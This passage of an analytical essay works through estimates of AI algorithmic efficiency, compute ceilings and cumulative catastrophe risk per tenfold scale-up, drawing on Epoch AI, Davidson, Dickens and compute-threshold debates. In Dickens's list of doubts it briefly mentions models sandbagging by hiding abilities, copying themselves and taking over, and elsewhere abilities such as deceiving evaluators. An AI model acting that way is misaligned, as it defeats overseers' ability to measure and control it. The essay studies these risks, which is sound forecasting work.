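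Controlled experiments give the lowest figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57x a year, rather than the 44x from multiplying the two. The runs used at most 1e19 FLOP and the test questions were fairly easy, so the experiment probably misses improvements that matter mainly in large models.

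The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow tenfold under these estimates if training compute stays fixed, grows 1.4x a year (as in the slow phase after spending plateaus), or grows 4x a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year (range) | Months, compute fixed | Months, compute 1.4x | Months, compute 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57x (1.49–1.65) | 61 | 35 | 15 |
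| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x (1.5–64) | 25 | 19 | 11 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1–50) | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x (2–50) | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| MIRI, overall view | 20x (2–200) | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of efficiency improvement is higher than most of its earlier estimates because it includes post-training, the stages after pretraining, for which little public data exists. If efficiency improves 10x a year, slowing compute growth from 4x to 1.4x a year adds only three months to the time each tenfold increase in effective compute takes. But this assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slowed.

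### How much of the gain depends on larger runs

Some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which takes larger runs.

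They extrapolated this trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data by a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

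So developers may have gained most of their efficiency by using a few old ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sparse transformer. As training runs grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x. If runs stopped growing, the advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too. They estimate that a developer who had stayed at 1e16 FLOP would have gained only about 20x over a decade. At that rate, 1.35x a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly eight years instead of two.

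However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The 2024 study credited the transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

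Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using benchmark scores for 809 models. They find that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and they expect progress there to slow significantly if compute growth slows.

That share is probably too high. It relies on a roughly 5,000-fold rise in training compute from the best early model, Llama 2 70B, to GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8e23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold rise would put GPT-4.5 at about 4e27 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4e25 FLOP, only 76 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. If the measured benefit per tenfold increase stays the same, this smaller rise in compute would account for about half as much of the improvement.

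Researchers may also need large runs to discover improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

Whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute depends on how easily research labor can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models. In the baseline model, labor and compute are good substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, they are almost perfect complements, so extra labor achieves little without extra compute. The data are limited, and the result depends heavily on which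 model is used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labor could become the bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research.

The best reply to this is that data improvements seem to depend less on scale. In Dwarkesh Patel's experiment, better data produced a 12-fold gain in runs of the same small size. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than old designs used at larger scale. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that automated researchers could test many changes to training data by trial and error.

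But large models may benefit less from careful filtering, because they can also learn from mediocre text, and developers can filter the existing web only so far. Epoch AI now considers an explosion of progress from software alone less likely than before, though it doesn't rule one out. A hardware ceiling would probably slow the growth of effective compute more than the table suggests, but there is little reason to expect that growth to stop.

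### What a tenfold increase buys

Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by roughly one standard deviation of human performance within a profession. In a field of two million people, one standard deviation takes someone from the middle, rank 1,000,000, to about rank 300,000. The next three standard deviations take them to about rank 50,000, then 2,700, then 63.

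His method in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is to compare two models on exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by these amounts:

- 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT
- 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for graduate school
- 1.2 on the LSAT, the law school exam
- 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE
- 1.9 on advanced placement calculus

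The average is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 tenfold increases, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, on programming contests and on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1.

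Two rougher comparisons give higher values. In people, a standard deviation of brain volume is about 12% and goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. A tenfold larger brain would be about 20 standard deviations larger, which implies a gain of 6 standard deviations in IQ. Greenblatt lowers this to between 3 and 5 after corrections. AlphaGo Zero's training record suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations, although a curve from a single run can make progress look too fast. Greenblatt's overall estimate is "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars", and he calls the post more speculative than his usual work.

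The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues allows a separate estimate, in which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 0.39 capability units, with k at 0.168. They also found that a model's capability predicts fairly well how long a task it can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Based on that relationship, the same tenfold increase makes the tasks about 4 times as long, or between 2.8 and 5.5 times with the lowest and highest values of k. Mertens and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where ten times the training compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

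All these averages hide large differences between kinds of training. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes either 10,000 times more reinforcement learning or 100 times more computation per answer. For o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, so the full rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. A chart for o3 supports this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

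Ten times more reinforcement learning therefore improves scores about as much as letting the model think three times longer. In line with this, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation, historically a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, would take 1,000 times more inference or a million times more reinforcement learning. The million-fold figure combines several rough relationships, and their slopes come mostly from one company's charts for one competition.

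Greenblatt and Ord interpret the step from o1 to o3 in compatible ways. One standard deviation on a mathematics competition is a large gain, but a customer could have got much of it by paying for longer answers from the older model. The gain from a tenfold increase in training compute therefore depends on whether the compute goes into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

### GPT-5 as a hard case

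GPT-5 illustrates how a new generation of models can improve without a scale-up in training compute. OpenAI released it less than half a year after GPT-4.5 and, according to Epoch AI, probably used less compute to train it. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 in the benchmark study, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. The difference of 0.56 is about a year of normal progress at the frontier. It is also slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which was trained with about three times as much compute as GPT-4.

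With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.56 corresponds to 28 times more effective compute, or 1.4 tenfold increases, although raw training compute did not increase. Counting scale-ups by model names would therefore give a different answer from counting FLOP, which matters for whether a risk estimate should use raw or effective compute.

The 28-fold gain in half a year may overstate how fast methods improved, because GPT-5's score comes from a setting in which it reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 doesn't do. Epoch AI has estimated that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute on some science and mathematics tests. If the same applies here, everything else accounts for a factor of about three.

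The comparison with Grok 4 also needs caution. Epoch AI says GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute and came out a month later. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year, which Epoch AI itself treats as an obvious outlier. A fifth of Grok 4's compute would also be 1e26 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. The training compute of these models is undisclosed, and the estimates are too uncertain to say exactly how much smaller GPT-5's run was.

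GPT-5 also doesn't show that large runs have become unnecessary. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 could have benefited from a larger model in the same way. If so, a hardware ceiling would eventually hold back smaller models too.

### How far software could go

Physical limits on software are harder to calculate than limits on chips. Forethought compares an estimate of the compute in a person's lifetime of learning, 1e24 FLOP, with a future model trained on 1e29 FLOP. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, training could become at least 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The middle of the total range is about 12 tenfold increases, which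 would take 25 years if efficiency tripled every year. Nobody knows how to build such a system, so the estimate at most suggests that software has a lot of room left to improve.

Progress would be much faster if AI took over the research. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would rise by 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. By his conversion, that would improve models by about 7 standard deviations. Epoch AI estimates a 15% chance of 5 orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

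Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that research would accelerate even without this feedback. They expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if compute stops growing soon and efficiency improves more slowly. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 20x a year from larger training runs, more inference and better methods combined. At half that rate, it could still overtake the labor of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

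Half the rate, on a logarithmic scale, is about 4.5x a year, or more than a millionfold over ten years. With hardware fixed, the growth depends on how much efficiency gains rely on larger runs. Over ten years, effective compute would grow 59,000-fold at 3x a year, but only 20-fold at the 1.35x a year that Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies for a fixed small scale.

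## Risk per scale-up: the model and its inputs

AI can keep improving after hardware growth slows, but a hardware ceiling still limits the number of further tenfold increases in training compute. To turn that number into a total risk, a forecaster needs a risk probability for each scale-up and a rule for combining them. The rule is simple arithmetic, but the probabilities are much harder to justify, and the best-known estimates are not given per tenfold increase.

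### Combining the risks

Let p₁ be the probability that the next scale-up leads to catastrophe. Let p₂ be the probability that the one after it does, given that the first didn't, and so on up to p_N for the last. Humanity avoids catastrophe only if it gets through every scale-up in turn, so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If three scale-ups carry risks of 1%, 3% and 10%, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.864, and the cumulative risk is 13.6%. The scale-ups don't have to be independent, because each risk is conditional on the earlier ones having gone well. "Catastrophe" could mean anything from a very deadly accident to human extinction, but it must mean the same thing for every scale-up.

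If every scale-up carries the same risk p, the cumulative risk over N scale-ups is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The values of p in this table are illustrative.

| Risk per scale-up | 3 scale-ups | 6 scale-ups | 10 scale-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 65% |

When the risks are small, adding them gives nearly the right total. Ten scale-ups at 0.4% each add up to 4%, and the true figure is 3.9%. At 10% each, adding gives 100%, but the true figure is 65%. In this table, the choice of p affects the total more than the number of scale-ups does. Going from three scale-ups to ten multiplies the total by about 2.4 to 3.3, while raising p from 0.4% to 10% multiplies it by 17 to 23.

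Past scale-ups do little to narrow the range. Training compute rose by about nine tenfold steps between AlexNet and Grok 4 without a catastrophe. The chance of that is 96% if each step carried a 0.4% risk, and 39% if each carried a 10% risk, so the record favors the lower figure by only 2.5 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because the early steps produced image classifiers and simple text generators that could hardly have caused a disaster. Extinction poses a further problem, because nobody would be left to record a scale-up that caused it.

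### Changing the size of the step

Forecasters also state risks per doubling, per model generation or per percentage increase. If the risk is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, the risk of increasing compute by a factor F is

1 − (1 − p)^(log₁₀ F)

where p is the risk per tenfold increase. A doubling is 0.30 of a tenfold step, so a risk of 10% per tenfold increase equals 1 − 0.9^0.30, or about 3.1% per doubling.

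| Increase in compute | Tenfold steps | Risk, if 1% per tenfold | Risk, if 10% per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0043 | 0.0043% | 0.046% |
| Doubling | 0.30 | 0.30% | 3.1% |
| Tenfold | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Hundredfold | 2 | 2.0% | 19% |

Confusing risk per tenfold increase with risk per doubling can change the total a great deal. Three tenfold increases are about ten doublings, so a 10% risk per doubling gives a total risk of 65%, while a 10% risk per tenfold increase gives 27%.

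### State risks and step risks

The formula does not include time, so three scale-ups at 10% risk each carry a total risk of 27% whether they take five years or twenty. This is a substantial assumption, and the distinction between state risk and step risk, from the study of existential risk, helps to explain it. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*.

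A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by 2030 is slightly higher than the chance that one hits it by 2029. People therefore have a reason to end a state risk as soon as they can. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The best time to make the move depends on the particular danger, with no general presumption for or against delay. The EA Forum gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

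A state risk of 2% a year, another illustrative figure, compounds to 10% over five years and 33% over twenty, regardless of how many models developers train in that time.

Bostrom applied the distinction to hardware progress. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book, explains that he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Faster hardware would then bring the step risk closer while avoiding little state risk. Kenzi Amodei, whose views the discussion summarizes, thought Bostrom was probably right about hardware but questioned some of his reasons. One of her counterarguments concerned the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that prevents almost all life from spreading visibly through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity and isn't AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom assumed.

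The cumulative formula treats each scale-up as a separate risk. Bostrom was mainly concerned with one transition, to machines far more intelligent than people. If the danger lies in a single transition, p for each scale-up is the chance that the transition happens during that scale-up, multiplied by the chance that it goes badly. Once the transition has gone well, later scale-ups add no risk, so the total risk can't exceed the chance of a bad transition. With a constant p, by contrast, the total approaches 100% as the number of scale-ups grows.

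AI also creates state risks, which the formula leaves out. Once a model exists that could help build a weapon, someone could misuse it in any later year, even if nobody trains a larger one.

### A risk estimate from judgment

One way to choose p is to ask how confident anyone can be that the next model is safe. Michael Dickens, who has written about AI risk, took this approach in 2025. He expected the next generation of large language models to be safe, but he thought nobody could put the chance of disaster below 0.4%. He gave four reasons for doubt:

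- Researchers predict capabilities from past trends in training, and a model could suddenly turn out much more capable than the trend suggests.
- Current models might be deliberately hiding their abilities, known as "sandbagging". Dickens thought this unlikely to be happening on a large scale, because testers have caught models doing it on some tasks.
- Nobody knows what level of ability a model would need to take over the world. A model less intelligent than the smartest people could still work faster than they do and copy itself. It might also improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond.
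- He might have overlooked something.

Dickens argued that nobody could be more than 99.9% confident on any of these points, which leaves at least 0.1% doubt about each. If the four doubts are independent and each is 0.1%, the chance that at least one is justified is 1 − 0.999⁴, or just under 0.4%.

The argument doesn't quite establish a minimum. The doubts may overlap, since a model that hides its abilities would also make the trend look wrong. If they overlapped completely, the total would be 0.1%. Being wrong about one of these points also might not lead to catastrophe, because a surprisingly capable model might have no tendency to seize power. If only one in ten such errors led to catastrophe, the total would fall to 0.04%.

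On the other hand, 0.1% leaves very little room for error in a field that often surprises forecasters. If each doubt had a 1% chance of being right, and one in ten of those cases led to catastrophe, the total would again be 0.4%. Dickens's figure reasonably illustrates how a fairly optimistic person can still arrive at a risk worth worrying about, but it isn't a measurement, and a careful person could defend a figure ten times lower or higher.

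His unit is also hard to convert into tenfold increases in compute. He wrote about the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6, or from Claude 4.5 to Claude 5, but the increase in compute varies from one generation to the next, as with GPT-5.

| If one generation is | 0.4% per generation becomes, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| a doubling | 1.3% |
| a tenfold increase | 0.4% |
| a hundredfold increase | 0.2% |

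If a generation uses no more training compute than the last, the conversion is impossible, and the risk must be attributed to effective compute or to something else. Some readers who replied to Dickens worried about such risks. One thought the greatest danger might come from models that keep learning while they work, because developers could then have a model train itself on whatever it fails at. Another said people should judge the next model together with the memory and tools its developers attach to it.

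Later events can't yet test the estimate. Claude Opus 5, which belongs to the generation Dickens had in mind, came out in 2026 and humanity has survived, but an event with a probability of 0.4% would almost certainly not have happened anyway. Dickens was also estimating the chance that the new model would put humanity on a path that inevitably ends in everyone's death, and people might not know for years that they were on such a path.

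This delay also complicates the cumulative formula, because each p is conditional on the previous scale-ups not leading to catastrophe, and nobody can check that condition if the disaster takes years to unfold. Forecasters who lower their estimate after each apparently harmless release may therefore be falsely reassured.

### A prior from compute trials

Another approach starts from a probability distribution over the compute needed for a major breakthrough. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

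The method treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure. By design, it doesn't take into account how close current systems seem to be to AGI. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system so far. Since 1.01^231 is about 10, one tenfold scale-up contains about 231 trials.

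Davidson counts percentage increases because nobody knows even roughly how many orders of magnitude of compute AGI needs. He supports this choice with a simple model of research:

yearly progress in A = δ × yearly increase in C × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, C is the compute of the largest system, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, and Davidson assumes it is below 1. A then grows in proportion to C^(1/(1 − φ)). If φ is 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in compute raises the level of technology by about 2%, regardless of the starting level of compute. Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to bring AGI.

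The estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The first trial has a 1/N probability of success, and n is the number of failures since then. The number of "virtual successes", v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds the original estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which an estimate of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

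The special case with N = 2 and v = 1 is Laplace's rule of succession. It works badly for AGI because, with one trial per year, it would have given the founders of AI research a 50% chance of building AGI in 1956 and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore starts from a much lower first-trial probability.

Under the same update rule, each safe scale-up lowers the estimated risk of the next, so cumulative risk grows more slowly. Suppose the first scale-up carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and v is 1. After nine safe scale-ups, the estimated risk of the tenth is 1/19, or 5.3%. The cumulative risk is 25% over three scale-ups, 40% over six and 53% over ten, compared with 27%, 47% and 65% when p stays constant. Davidson doesn't apply his rule to catastrophe, and the 10% is only an illustration. Lowering the estimate is justified only if people would notice a catastrophe before the next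 scale-up.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson found that the first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. He first estimated it for a one-year trial, using four comparisons.

| Comparison | Suggested probability per year | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | most informative |
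| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 (cautious) or 1/300 (aggressive) | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of about 1/300. The central value implies a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, which Epoch AI's explanation gives as his best guess. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The comparison with mathematical conjectures has the best data but is the least relevant. Raising the value from 1/3000 to 1/50, the range he tested, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%.

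Converting to compute trials requires more assumptions, and Davidson tries several methods. One uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute.

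His other methods use two biological estimates of compute, 1e24 FLOP for a human brain's first 30 years and 1e41 FLOP for the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors. The "lifetime" method gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 1e24 FLOP, counting trials from 1956. The "evolution" method gives it a 50% chance by 1e41 FLOP, counting from 1e21 FLOP, roughly what a brain uses in two weeks. A log-uniform version assigns 4% to each of the 20 tenfold steps between 1e21 and 1e41 FLOP and the remaining 20% to the possibility that AGI needs more.

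We can use these methods to estimate the chance of AGI in the next scale-up after Grok 4, assuming no system so far counts as AGI. The calculation for the evolution method is as follows.

- From 1e21 to 1e41 FLOP is 20 scale-ups, or about 4,620 trials, so the first-trial probability is about 1/4,620.
- From 1e21 FLOP to Grok 4's 5e26 is 5.7 scale-ups, or about 1,320 failures.
- The next trial has a chance of 1 ÷ (4,620 + 1,320), or about 0.017%.
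- Over the next 231 trials, the chance is 231 ÷ (5,940 + 231), or 3.7%.

| Method | Scale-ups from the start to a 50% chance | Scale-ups from the start to Grok 4 | Chance of AGI in the next scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compared with compute | about 27 | 21 | 2.0% |
| Lifetime | 18 | 21 | 2.5% |
| Evolution | 20 | 5.7 | 3.7% |
| Log-uniform | 12.5 | 5.7 | 5.2% |

These figures extend Davidson's method but aren't his own. The starting odds in the first row are inferred from his published results. For the other three rows, the same calculation starting from GPT-3 gives probabilities for 2036 within about one percentage point of his.

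Compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected. In his conservative case, the largest run of 2036 would cost $100 million, and computing would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Such a run would use about 6.5e26 FLOP, which Grok 4 nearly reached in 2025. In his framework, most of the trials he expected between 2020 and 2036 had taken place by 2025.

### Objections to the trial model

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless". The commenter accepted a series of trials as a rough model of AI research but rejected the first-trial probability, arguing that the research had no clear-cut first trial, that nobody could give one a sensible probability, and that this probability would be uninformative about later trials.

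Davidson has a good answer to part of this. The inputs describe a probability distribution over the total compute that AGI requires, so nobody has to believe in literal trials. A forecaster can choose that distribution directly, for example by estimating how likely AGI is within a certain number of scale-ups. Setting that probability first also makes the result almost independent of the size of a trial. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

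The rest of the objection still stands, because the comparisons behind this distribution are weak. Davidson argues that other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would change his result by less than a factor of two, but he admits that the argument is inconclusive. The argument also doesn't answer someone who rejects those inputs.

A more serious problem for scale-up risk is that Davidson's basic model makes the first trial the most promising, because each failure lowers the estimated chance of success on the next. This is unrealistic, since AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. He also tests models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these, the chance per trial starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. In the log-uniform version, the chance rises from 5.2% in the next scale-up to 9.7% in the tenth, and keeps rising until the compute level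 at which AGI should already have arrived.

Dickens also thought the risk was rising. He said he would have made much the same argument a year earlier, but his estimate had since gone up slightly, mainly because AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He accepted that a longer record makes the trend more reliable but thought being closer to AGI mattered more. This seems the better view for dangerous abilities, because a safe scale-up from a weak model is little evidence that a scale-up from a strong one will be safe. So p could easily rise even as the safety record gets longer.

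### From AGI to catastrophe

The arrival of AGI isn't a catastrophe in itself. To get a risk per scale-up from Davidson's method, a forecaster has to multiply by a further probability:

risk per scale-up = chance that AGI arrives × chance that its arrival leads to catastrophe

The method provides only the first of these. If one arrival in ten led to catastrophe, the range of 2.0% to 5.2% would become 0.2% to 0.5%, close to Dickens's figure. If half did, it would become 1.0% to 2.6%. Both fractions are illustrative, and the agreement with Dickens comes largely from choosing one in ten.

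Even if AGI always ended in catastrophe, these priors would put the risk from the next scale-up at about 5% at most. Anyone who puts p at 10% must therefore rely on other evidence, such as signs that current systems are close to AGI, or must expect catastrophes that don't require AGI. For instance, a system far short of AGI might help someone carry out a devastating attack. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, and he says some people will consider it the most important evidence. His results are a useful starting point for a forecaster who knows little about current models, but they are a poor final estimate for someone who knows a lot about them.

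### Whether compute is the right unit

Dickens counts model generations and Davidson counts increases in compute, but both assume that danger grows as developers build bigger models. Governments made a similar assumption when they used training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act does this, and a 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 1e26 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this use with scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals, and more people will rely on it. Compute is also practical to use because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and a developer who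 cuts compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model.

However, they recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that regulators should examine more closely. They call it a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, so they don't want compute alone to determine what safety measures a developer must take. They consider capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute better indicators of danger, but harder to measure.

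Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the language-model cases they knew of. That reason is weaker now that reinforcement learning has begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute at some companies. They also report that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, or 0.7 to 1.3 scale-ups. A count based on pretraining alone could therefore miss a capability gain as large as a full scale-up.

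Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. Her main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters beat a growing number of larger ones over two years. Hooker attributes this to better data, better training methods, and techniques that use more computation when a model answers. She adds that some harms that grow with model size, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, already occur in models far below the legal thresholds.

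These comparisons are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they seem. They measure parameters rather than compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they reflect yearly efficiency gains and don't show that extra compute achieves little at any given time. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency is improving and expect this to gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

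Hooker's other main argument is a stronger objection to using a risk per scale-up. She finds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, even when they can predict average performance fairly well. Catastrophic risk probably depends on specific abilities, such as hacking or deceiving evaluators. If these appear unpredictably, some scale-ups may carry almost no risk and others a great deal, so a constant p is at best an average over them.

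The two sides disagree more about regulation than about the cumulative model. A regulator has to judge individual AI models from the same year, while the cumulative model only assumes that danger tracks compute across several tenfold steps. Hooker's examples don't contradict that assumption. But the cumulative model relies on compute more heavily than Heim and Koessler do, because it assigns a probability to each step, while they only use compute to flag large AI models for inspection. Counting scale-ups at the frontier also misses the added risk from small AI models that grow more dangerous each year.

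## How a ceiling changes cumulative risk

A hardware ceiling limits N, the number of remaining scale-ups in the formula for cumulative risk. We know of no published model that combines a hardware ceiling with p, the risk per scale-up, so the table below is our own arithmetic. It applies three illustrative values of p to some of the stopping points from earlier sections.

| Where scaling stops | Scale-ups beyond Grok 4 | Total risk if p is 1% | If p is 5% | If p is 10% |
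|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ceiling for 2030, 2e29 FLOP | 2.6 | 2.6% | 12% | 24% |
| Slow growth until 2040 | 4.0 | 3.9% | 19% | 34% |
| Slow growth until 2050 | 5.4 | 5.3% | 24% | 43% |
| Landauer's limit and solar power on Earth | about 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |

If scaling stopped permanently at 2e29 FLOP rather than after 12 scale-ups, cumulative risk would be 48 percentage points lower with p at 10%, but only 9 points lower with p at 1%. Hardware limits will probably slow growth around 2030 rather than end it, so the first row is best read as the risk up to about then.

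### When the number of scale-ups is uncertain

Nobody knows N, and using its average in the formula overstates the risk. Suppose p is 10% and N is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The cumulative risk is 19% for two scale-ups and 65% for ten, so the forecaster's risk estimate should be their average, 42%. Using the average of 6 scale-ups would instead give 47%.

The difference arises because each further scale-up adds less to cumulative risk, since the tenth, for example, can cause a catastrophe only if the first nine haven't. Going from 6 scale-ups to 10 therefore adds 18 percentage points, while going from 6 to 2 removes 28. A forecaster who wants a single number for N in this example should use 5.2.

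For the near future, averaging the risks across possible numbers of scale-ups gives almost the same result as calculating the risk at the average number. Epoch AI's range for electric power in 2030 would allow 1.6 to 3.6 scale-ups beyond Grok 4. Averaging the risks at those two ends gives 23.5%, compared with 24.0% at the central count of 2.6. The difference is larger for someone who can't say whether scaling will stop at 2.6 scale-ups or continue to 12. Averaging those two risks gives 48%, while using the average of 7.3 scale-ups gives 54%.

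### When the risk itself is uncertain

Uncertainty about p has the same effect. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, its average is 10%. Over ten scale-ups, the cumulative risk is 10% with the low value and 88% with the high value, for an average of 49%. If p were known to be 10%, the cumulative risk would be 65%. Over three scale-ups the difference is much smaller, with a cumulative risk of 25% when p is uncertain and 27% when it is known.

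Uncertainty about p also means that the estimated risk should fall with each safe scale-up, provided people would notice a catastrophe in time. After three safe scale-ups, the low value of p has a probability of 65% and the high value 35%, so the expected risk of the fourth scale-up is 7.4% instead of 10%.

How the two uncertainties are related matters more than either one alone. An example can use the same two values for each, 1% or 19% for p and 2 or 10 for N.

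| Relation between p and N | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI goes with few scale-ups | 22% |
| No relation | 33% |
| Dangerous AI goes with many scale-ups | 45% |

The third case is plausible. Scaling continues longest if revenue from AI covers the cost of chips and power, and the systems that could bring in that much revenue, those able to do most human work, are probably also more dangerous. The first case would hold if early accidents led governments to stop further scaling. Treating the ceiling and the risk as independent could therefore make the estimate of cumulative risk wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction.

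### A single dangerous level of compute

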